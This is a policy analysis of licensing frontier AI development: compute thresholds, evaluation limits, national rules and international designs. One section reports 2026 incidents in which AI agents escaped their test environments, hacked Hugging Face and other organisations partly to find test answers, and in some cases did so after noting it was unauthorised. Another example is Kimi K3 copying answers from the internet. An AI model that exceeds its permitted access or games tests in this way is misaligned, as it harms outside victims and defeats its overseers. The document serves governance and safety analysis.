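The chance of at least one accident is 1 minus the product of each jurisdiction's chance of avoiding one. Without licences, that is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6% a year. If four of the five jurisdictions license their developers, it is 1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.98), or about 2.4%. If all five do, it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

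Developers in the four licensed jurisdictions may then notice that the fifth has no such rules. If the risk moves along with the development, and each unlicensed share of it carries the old 2%, the benefit shrinks quickly:

| Situation | Chance of an accident in one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No licences | 9.6% | 64% |
| Four licensed, nobody moves | 2.4% | 21% |
| Four licensed, a quarter of their development moves to the fifth | 4.2% | 35% |
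| Four licensed, half moves | 6.1% | 47% |
| Four licensed, all of it moves | 9.6% | 64% |
| Five licensed | 0.5% | 5% |

If all the developers move, the four governments lose their AI industries and are no safer than before. The ten-year column matters because the world has to avoid an irreparable harm in every one of those years.

The fifth government may be happy with this, because it gets the jobs and tax revenue while people everywhere share the risk. Türk had this sort of competition in mind when he urged China and the United States, the leaders in frontier AI, to align their approaches to avoid a "race to the bottom", Global Issues reports. He was giving a warning and did not claim that developers had already fled strict rules.

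It is unclear how easily developers could move abroad. Frontier training takes huge data centres and chips that come from a handful of factories, as the Common Dreams essay notes, so a developer can't relocate quickly. But it could rent computing capacity abroad or build its next data centre there. A government would struggle to stop such a gradual move with a national licence unless it also controlled what its companies did in other countries.

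### AI agents that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had attacked real organisations while developers were testing them. These incidents are the best available evidence on whether voluntary practice is good enough.

The most serious incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI, agents that it had tried to isolate reached the internet, exchanged messages on an improvised board and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July, largely to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code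 repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It later concluded that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

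OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them connected. One model continued even after its reasoning had identified the target as real, while the newest model stopped once it had recognised this. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

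The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Axios reports that Meta has since said its models also hacked real systems during testing, which makes such a pattern more plausible.

The breaches are strong evidence that containment was poor at leading companies. OpenAI left an existing safeguard off, and Anthropic didn't look for problems until a competitor had reported some. OpenAI also set the scope of the outside review. It asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first warning signs had appeared weeks earlier. However, both companies published embarrassing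 details and tightened their controls without a regulator ordering them to.

It is much less clear whether a licence would have prevented the breaches. A deployment licence would have done little to prevent the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. A development licence could have required OpenAI to run its monitors on every test, and Anthropic to check for open internet connections beforehand. But an inspector might well have missed the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, some of which were previously unknown. A licensing authority would also want more of this kind of testing, since it could hardly judge how good a model is at hacking without testing it.

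The breaches are even weaker evidence for a global licence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American companies, so an American law could have covered them. The breaches also caused no irreparable harm. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the damage as apparently limited, though it predicts that robust containment will take years and that more models may escape in the meantime.

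### Were these just engineering failures?

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed".

Anthropic's account of its own cases is fairly close to LeCun's description. The company regards them as mainly an operational failure, because its models believed that they were attacking a simulation. OpenAI's case fits the description less well. Some of its agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and did it anyway. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment (making models pursue what their developers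 intend) as much as a failure of security.

Even if LeCun is right about the cause, regulation could still be useful. Many plane crashes are engineering failures, and governments license airlines partly for that reason. Around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, took roughly this position in an open letter on 13 October. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they conceded some of the incidents were "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they still wanted an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, because they considered voluntary commitments inadequate. They did not ask for the body to license anyone.

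LeCun's view is a stronger objection to the first step of the argument. If better test environments would solve the problem, then the breaches are ordinary security lapses whose victims a company can compensate, and they are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Türk's spokesperson, however, said the Hugging Face incident suggested that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards, according to GDN Online. The next few years could distinguish the two readings, because if LeCun is right, breaches should become rare once companies fix their test environments.

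### Enforcing the laws that exist

When 20 countries proposed in September to explore an international institution, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, replied that the world was losing control of AI companies, not of a technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, cash.ch reports. Spielkamp said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European legislation and anti-hacking laws and by making developers liable. He expected the reckless behaviour to end quickly if chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

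In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to a debate that extreme optimists and pessimists dominate.

Some officials are already taking this route. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach in August, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act enough to deal with rogue systems, CNA reports.

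Spielkamp is surely right about speed, and personal penalties have the further advantage that a chief executive can go to prison even if the company can't pay for the damage. But anti-hacking laws usually require intent, and OpenAI says no human directed its agents' attack. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also calls for lawmakers to clarify liability straight away, but warns that lawsuits take years and that fines may be trivial for companies of this size. It therefore favours personal liability for executives, with regulation where the threat of liability isn't enough. That threat also works best on people who know they are taking a risk. Anthropic's staff thought their tests were offline, although the prospect of prison might have made them check.

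Governments can start enforcement now and introduce a licence later, without waiting for a treaty. The Common Dreams essay proposes that the new US Congress, within its first hundred days, require a federal licence for any frontier developer that wants to sell shares to the public. In the five-jurisdiction example, if no developer relocates, each jurisdiction that joins adds about the same reduction in risk. Licensing in four of the five therefore achieves about four-fifths of the possible reduction, so early members gain a good deal before the treaty is complete.

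This assumes that the five jurisdictions host equal shares of AI development. If the one that stayed out hosted four-fifths of it, licensing the others would cut the yearly risk only from 9.6% to 7.9%. A coalition without the United States and China might leave out a similar share.

Universal membership could also require weaker rules. Suppose the fifth state agrees to join only if everyone accepts a weaker licence, which cuts each jurisdiction's risk from 2% to 1%. The yearly chance of an accident somewhere would be about 4.9%, roughly twice what four strict jurisdictions could achieve on their own. The strict group would do better than the weak global licence until about a third of its development had moved to the fifth state.

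## What would a developer have to do to get and keep a licence?

Nobody has written a full rulebook for a global licence. Nearly all the detailed proposals are for national licences, and a global regime would probably borrow heavily from them. Many of their conditions appear in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. This section illustrates the conditions with a hypothetical developer, Halden, which wants to train a language model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

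### Does the rule cover Halden?

Halden can estimate its training compute before it starts. A common formula is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For each token, the computers do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one token. If all of Halden's are active, the result is:

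6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Halden would have to apply for a training licence under ControlAI's scheme, which requires one from 10²⁵ FLOP. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure Anderljung and colleagues use as an example, Halden could start training without a licence.

Regulators like compute thresholds because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, as Belfield (2025) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Regulators and developers can both know in advance how much compute a model will use. Compute is also expensive, so developers above the threshold can usually afford to comply.

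The trouble is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year:

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | With a fixed line at 10²⁵ | With a line that falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Licence needed | Licence needed (line at 10²⁵) |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Licence needed | Licence needed (line at 0.33 × 10²⁵) |
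| 2 | 0.4 × 10²⁵ | No licence needed | Licence needed (line at 0.11 × 10²⁵) |

A fixed line would stop covering Halden's capability after about 14 months. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the line could be lowered by a formula based on how well newer models do on standard tests. That would keep the capability covered, but more developers would need a licence every year. After five years the line in this example would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP, only 20 times Belfield's figure for GPT-2, a model from 2019. A licence meant for a few giant companies would then apply to many small ones. Anderljung and colleagues accept that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to focus on how people use them.

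The formula also covers only the main training run. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that later training, and extra computation while a model works on an answer, have made models much better at complex problems. Somebody could also further train a published model that was just below the threshold. To address this, Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimum requirements for publishing models that used a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute.

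### Why not measure capability directly?

A capability threshold would be closer than a compute threshold to what people worry about, such as whether a model can help design a pathogen. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute figure. Anderljung and colleagues list some capabilities that might count, including helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

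But Halden can't test a model before it exists, so it wouldn't know whether it needed a development licence. It could train small versions and extrapolate, but dangerous capabilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. The results also depend on the tester, because a skilled team with good tools will uncover more of a model's capabilities than a hurried one. A developer that can avoid licensing if its tests find nothing has little reason to test thoroughly.

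Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if the risk of harm is significantly higher with access to the model than without it. By that standard, a dangerous model could stop counting as dangerous once society has better defences.

A sensible regime would probably use compute to decide who has to apply and capability tests to decide what happens to them next. Some proposals also consider the developer's size. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would apply to a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

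### Permission to train

Halden might need one licence or several, depending on how the system is designed. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), an analysis by a RAND policy researcher, describes several designs. The authority could grant a single licence at the start, with duties that continue through training and release. It could license each stage separately, so that the data centre's owner, the developer and whoever deploys the model each need permission. Or it could require only a deployment licence, but refuse it if the developer had trained the model carelessly. This last design is the lightest, but it does not address the risk that the model is stolen before Halden applies.

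Belfield expects the requirements for a development licence to grow in stages. At first a developer would only have to notify the government of a large training run. Later it would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators prepare. The safety case would cover the capabilities and risks the developer expects, the developer's security, and its plans for testing. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the run before it began.

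*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would require more of developers. Before starting to develop a model, they would have to make a safety case for its release. Halden would therefore have to argue about a model whose abilities it could only guess at. It could still make useful commitments, such as stating which test results would make it stop.

A developer would have to keep its models secure, because a thief who copies the parameters has the whole model. Belfield cites a RAND scale of security levels that runs from SL1 to SL5. At SL3 a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and at SL5 it should withstand the most capable states. By his account, no AI company had reached SL3 in September 2024. If a licensing authority had required SL3 then, it would have had to refuse every company, which would have amounted to a temporary ban. At the highest levels,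 companies may also need help from their own countries' intelligence services, which is awkward for a global licence because some states could offer much better help than others.

The second condition is containment, which became urgent after AI agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026. The most prominent proposal is the scientists' letter of October 2026, which had 463 signatories from 34 countries according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, and 499 by 19 October according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). The signatories want anyone who develops, tests or deploys models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strong containment immediately, and at first to "default to air gapping", which means cutting the models off from the internet and other outside networks. An international body would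 then set standards for safer ways of connecting them.

A licensing authority could easily make the letter's first request a condition of the licence. Halden would have to keep a model with strong hacking skills offline until it met the new standards. If applied strictly to deployment, this would be harsher than most licensing proposals, because customers normally reach a model over the internet. The scientists allow exceptions, but InfoCom reports that they want developers to weigh what a connected model may do against how poorly anyone can predict its behaviour. They call finding that balance a major challenge for AI researchers and security specialists, so an authority couldn't yet set a rule for it.

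Regulators would also have to decide how precisely to write such conditions. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles under close supervision, and adding rules as regulators learn. This seems right for one country but is harder for a global licence, because two national regulators could apply the same principle to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

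### Checks during training

Halden now has its licence and starts training, which may take months. Smith would make it test the model at regular intervals and prove that it had done so. Anderljung and colleagues think it may make sense to require risk assessments of the copies of a model that developers already save partway through training. They also suggest that developers avoid large jumps, perhaps by limiting how much more compute a new model may use than the largest one known to be safe.

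The authority would also need to examine how Halden uses the model internally. Staff often use a model long before customers can, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers requiring developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors. He is generally wary of new regulation but finds this idea more practical than a ban on self-improving AI.

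Outsiders would do part of the testing. Anderljung and colleagues argue that evaluators need expertise and enough access, time and money for this testing to be useful. They also need political permission. CNA reports that until 11 October 2026 the Trump administration was blocking American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Under a global licence, a government that did this could stop its own developers from qualifying.

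Somebody also has to pay the evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again might still be lenient. An authority could reduce this risk by collecting the fees and choosing the evaluators itself.

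Even good evaluators' tests can have loopholes. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment built on the British institute's framework and copied answers from the internet.

### Permission to release

Halden finishes training and applies for a deployment licence. Anderljung and colleagues sort models into four groups, which an authority could turn into four decisions:

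- If the assessment makes severe risks look extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
- If it finds no severe risk but leaves a lot of uncertainty, the developer limits who can get the parameters and watches the model closely for a period, perhaps 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer adds safeguards, such as checking customers' identities and restricting further training of the model.
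- If the risk is severe and no safeguard can reliably reduce it, the developer keeps the model locked away and considers deleting it.

Their example for the third group is an assistant that can help create vaccines but, without safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. An authority that could only approve or reject the assistant would have to either give up the vaccines or allow the predictions. Belfield likewise wants regulators to be able to ask for more tests, safeguards or training before they decide.

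*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further and proposes authorising a system only for a particular place, purpose and set of conditions, using a score for risk, alignment, effects on others, control and auditability. That could suit an AI system that runs part of a hospital, but it fits a frontier model badly because millions of people use the same model for purposes that nobody listed in advance.

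### What a passed test proves

All of these decisions rely on tests, and in 2024 Smith described the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy. Some of its limits come from arithmetic and will remain as the science matures.

Suppose evaluators run 3,000 independent tests on Halden's model and never see it do anything dangerous. They can be 95% confident only that the true rate of dangerous responses is below about 1 in 1,000. If users then make 10 million similar requests a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 10,000 dangerous responses daily.

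Anthropic found six break-ins in its 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a programme of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of catching at least one. The comparison is rough because the runs were not identical or fully independent, but it suggests that a small test programme could easily miss the failures that matter most.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Anderljung and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a model can deceive them about its capabilities, but a model that deceives well would pass this check by hiding that ability.

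So an authority would have good reason to refuse a licence after a failed test, but only a fairly weak reason to grant one after a pass. A careful authority would also ask how quickly Halden could notice a problem after release and withdraw the model. It would have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, which no test can settle. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and who would judge a model safe enough. In a national system, presumably officials who answer to a legislature would do both. In a global one, a state might have to live with a judgement that its own voters would reject.

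Many states are also short of the necessary skills. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment, and fewer than 30% had such arrangements for reporting incidents.

### Reports, renewal and suspension

Once the model is on the market, Smith would require Halden to monitor it, possibly including its inputs and outputs, and to report new dangers. The October letter would make developers report containment failures to the proposed international body, which would eventually publish them. Other developers can clearly learn from such reports, though companies may dislike the requirement. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

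A developer would need to repeat the assessment. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter version every three months or so, and another before any large update, because users discover new ways to get more out of a model. Halden could therefore face stricter conditions without having done anything wrong.

A licence with an end date makes this easier to enforce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out very large training runs only with a valid digital licence. The authority could withdraw permission by not renewing the licence, and the developer would have to show regularly that it still qualified.

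Suspending a model that runs on the developer's own servers is technically easy. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company shut off both. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access ended on 12 June and resumed on 1 July. Congress didn't write export law to judge model safety. A licence would at least give the developer a known standard and a way to appeal.

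A developer's financial commitments could make officials reluctant to suspend its licence. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part is about $41 billion a year. If a developer with such commitments had to stop its whole business for three months, it would still owe about $10 billion for that period. An authority would also need milder measures, such as switching off one risky feature, because it might never dare to order a full suspension.

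### National rules that come close

China has the nearest thing to a deployment licence. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, which in practice decides whether the service can launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. But the rules don't apply to research that stays inside a company, so they don't work as a development licence. The tests are also largely about content, including political content, so a model that is good at hacking could still pass them.

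The American states of California, New York and Illinois have taken a different route, passing laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. New York's legislature originally wanted to prohibit the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law is much closer to California's.

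| Rule | Status | What the developer must do | What the authority can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | In force since 2023 | Assess security and file before public launch | Offering an unfiled service to the public, but not training |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and report serious incidents | Concealing or misstating catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
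| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Breaches of these duties, with fines |
| Illinois's law | Enacted | Meet transparency, safety-framework and incident-reporting duties | Breaches of these duties |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Draft | Test models, publish results and accept outside evaluation | Release or use of a model, if a federal judge agrees |

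In California, then, Halden could release a model that did badly on its own safety tests, as long as it followed its published framework and told the truth about the results.

Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, The News International reports. Senate negotiators want to give the government a similar power and impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

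Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a judge that a model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

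A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, while a power to block a model puts it on the government. Under Anthropic's draft, Halden could release its model unless the government proved that it was dangerous. Under a licence, Halden would have to wait until it had shown that the model was safe enough. Often nobody will know much about a new model, and in those cases a licence would delay a release that the draft would allow.

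### Would licences protect the big companies?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, thinks licences are the wrong tool. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he draws on his experience with more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcasters were supposed to serve the public in return for their licences. He says the industry weakened those duties until the licences mostly protected the businesses that held them. He expects AI licences to enrich incumbents in the same way.

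Spectrum licensing is an imperfect comparison. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the FCC has to turn away some applicants even if they would follow every rule. An AI authority would have no such reason to limit the number of licences and could give one to every developer that met the conditions.

The conditions themselves could still favour big companies. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year (an invented figure) regardless of a developer's size. That is 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that spends $100 million. Waiting is also worse for the smaller company, which may have no other product to sell while officials study its application.

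Governments could exempt small developers, as the size limits in Anthropic's framework would do. But as training costs fall, exempt companies could develop dangerous models. If a dangerous capability costs $3 billion to develop today and efficiency improves threefold a year, it will cost about $330 million in two years, and a company could then develop it while staying below the $1 billion research limit. Anderljung and colleagues prefer subsidies. If the government paid three-quarters of the small developer's bill, the developer's cost would fall to 5% of its budget and the safety conditions would still apply. Subsidies seem better than exemptions for any model above the threshold, although taxpayers would help pay for dangerous technology.

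Anderljung and colleagues admit that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may end up serving it. They want strong competition enforcement alongside the licence. Wheeler would rather have a new agency set standards for the effects of all AI products. He gives the example of a talking Elmo toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio signals and carried a seal to show it. A seal required before sale, though, is close to a deployment licence. His stronger point, which few supporters of frontier licensing would dispute, is that fraud and discrimination don't require a frontier model, so a licence for a few large developers would leave most everyday harms to other laws.

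### Models that nobody can recall

Wheeler also warns of "pirate AI". When he ran the FCC, it shut down an illegal radio station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. People can run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, just as discreetly. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that users can simply strip out the developer's safeguards.

A licensing authority cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights. If Halden runs its model on its own servers, the authority can order changes to the model or suspend it. Once Halden has published the weights, people will have copies in dozens of countries, and suspension would achieve little. A government that allowed publication would in effect be allowing it for every other country too.

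*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* therefore treats releasing a model's weights and offering access through the developer's servers as needing separate approval. Before approving a release of weights, an authority could have experts remove the model's safeguards and train it further for harmful purposes, then test the result. The vaccine assistant would probably fail. It might get a licence as a hosted service with identity checks, but the developer couldn't enforce those checks on people who downloaded the weights.

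Wheeler values open models because they let small companies compete with the giants, so refusing to license the most capable ones would make his complaint about incumbents more justified. This drawback is easiest to accept if the authority restricts only models that fail a specific test for severe danger. Restricting open models out of general suspicion would hurt many developers whose models could do little harm.

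### If no test is good enough

Advocates of a ban object to licensing for almost the opposite reason. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that evaluations before deployment fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He argues that developers grow their systems from data without understanding how they work inside, and cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens in AI models. Miotti sees no technical way for humans to stay in control of systems vastly smarter than they are, so he wants an international prohibition. If he is right, an authority could never have the evidence it would need to license such a system.

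The limits of testing support much of this argument. Passing a test is weak evidence that a system is free of rare failures, and even weaker if the system can recognise tests and behave well in them. A sufficiently capable model could also become dangerous during training, before there is a finished system to test.

But an authority that can't find enough evidence of safety can refuse every application. Developers would then face a ban in practice, though it could be lifted if the science improved. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement similarly sets conditions for lifting its ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

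The main disagreement is about how far to trust the authority. Its officials might approve a system because a company has spent billions on it, or because they fear that a rival state is ahead. A prohibition in a treaty would take longer to undo. That delay might prevent a terrible mistake, but it would be a serious drawback if researchers found a reliable way to control such systems, or if the danger turned out to be smaller than Miotti thinks.

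Officials enforcing a ban would also have to decide which projects it covered, using much the same imperfect measures of compute and capability. Lorica asks, for example, whether a prohibition on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Even under ControlAI's own scheme, a regulator would have to judge how close each new model came to the prohibited level.

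## Who would issue the licences?

Under direct licensing, an international body would grant a licence to Halden, the hypothetical developer that wants to train a model using 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under certified-state licensing, Halden's national regulator would grant the licence, and an international body would certify that country's regulatory regime. In a market-access club, a group of states would let Halden sell in their joint market only if it met their common rules.

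Suppose Halden's home government wants to approve the model, but other governments doubt that Halden can contain it. The table shows who would decide under each design. None of the designs is specified in every detail, so some cells give the natural reading.

| | Direct licensing | Certified-state licensing | Market-access club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The international body | The international body sets a minimum, and states can add to it | The member governments |
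| Who decides on Halden? | The international body | Halden's national regulator | A member's regulator or a joint office |
| Who hears Halden's appeal? | An international tribunal | National courts | The courts of the member that refused, or a joint tribunal |
| What if the home state and the international body disagree? | The international decision prevails | The licence stands, but the state could lose its certificate | Halden can train and sell at home, but not sell in the club |

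### One office for the whole world

Under direct licensing, Halden would send its plans to an international office, whose staff would examine them and decide whether to grant a licence. Its home government could argue on its behalf but could not overrule the decision. If Halden started training without a licence, though, the office would have no police to stop it and would have to rely on the same government that had wanted to approve the model.

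Under Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, an international organisation would register or license the interfaces (APIs) through which customers' software usually reaches a powerful model on the developer's servers. A developer that broke the organisation's principles could lose its registration and its access keys, and Bayer thinks this would work without coercion by states. Licensed interfaces might also get their own internet domain, .aiapi, so that customers could see who was registered.

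Halden would need only a deployment licence, so it could train the model and use it inside the company without asking anyone. Bayer accepts that the scheme would not cover such closed systems, or unregistered and cloned interfaces. An interface licence would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The government of the country hosting Halden's servers could also order the company to keep serving customers, whatever the registry decided.

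Some proposals for a central body go well beyond licensing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any model above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Under this treaty, Halden's training run would be illegal everywhere. A joint laboratory would end the race between companies at the frontier, but the body that supervised everyone else would also be building the most powerful models.

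### Certify the state and let it license the company

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for certified-state licensing. Its 12 authors include academics, policy researchers and two Microsoft employees. The paper proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would set minimum standards and certify "jurisdictions", meaning states and their regulatory systems. The IAIO would check whether a state had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them.

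Halden would deal with its own national regulator. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP as an example threshold, and Halden's training run would be well above it. Before training, Halden would submit details of its methods, data and hardware, and either the company or outside evaluators would assess the risks. Halden would also need a licence as a company, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third kind of licence and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers or for unlicensed projects. The IAIO would not rule on any of these applications.

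The main reason for keeping the IAIO away from companies is secrecy. To test models properly, evaluators may need to see how a developer builds them, and an international official who learned those methods could pass them to a rival state. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to act as a "firewall" against this. They also expect national regulators to respond faster than a body like the IAEA, which refers violations to the UN Security Council. Governments could also choose their own way to meet the standards, which makes the plan easier to accept.

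The firewall would make it harder for the IAIO to write good standards, because it would need to know roughly what the best developers can do, and their governments may not want to tell it. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings for the director and a few staff, like those the IAEA arranged for national intelligence. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, but other governments would then have to accept the recommendation on trust.

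Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of AI products whose supply chains included uncertified states, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those states. Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too, so each government hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues would therefore make applying the trade rules a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate.

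They admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch and could unravel if one important state left. They also think world trade law would allow the restrictions under its exceptions for safety and national security, as long as governments did not use them as disguised protectionism.

Suppose Halden's regulator grants the licence and the IAIO considers this reckless. The IAIO could not cancel the licence. It could withdraw the state's certificate, but that would hurt every AI exporter in the country, including those that had done nothing wrong. This penalty makes sense against a government that keeps approving dangerous models, but it is much less useful against a single bad decision, which might be enough to cause serious harm if it involves a frontier model. If the country were the United States, the other members would also have to give up AI products that their own economies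 depend on.

The IAIO could have a milder power, such as telling members not to recognise a particular licence. That would fix much of the problem, but the IAIO would then be judging individual models, and its officials would need the access that the firewall is supposed to deny them.

The plan also excludes AI that a state builds for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues defend this exclusion by arguing that arms control is slow and that most frontier development happens in companies. Still, a government that disliked the civilian rules could take over Halden's project and finish it in secret.

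### A club that controls its own market

A market-access club judges developers wherever they are based, so Halden's home state doesn't have to join. An early version of the idea is Emmanuel Macron's suggestion that companies accept the Paris principles in return for access to markets. The EU's AI Act already keeps non-compliant systems off the European market.

Halden might apply to the regulator of one member state, with the other members agreeing to recognise the decision. If the regulator refused, Halden could appeal in that state, but it could also ignore the club and sell elsewhere. Its choice would depend on the size of the club's market. If compliance cost $1 billion and Halden expected to earn $10 billion worldwide after other costs, it would comply when more than a tenth of those earnings came from the club.

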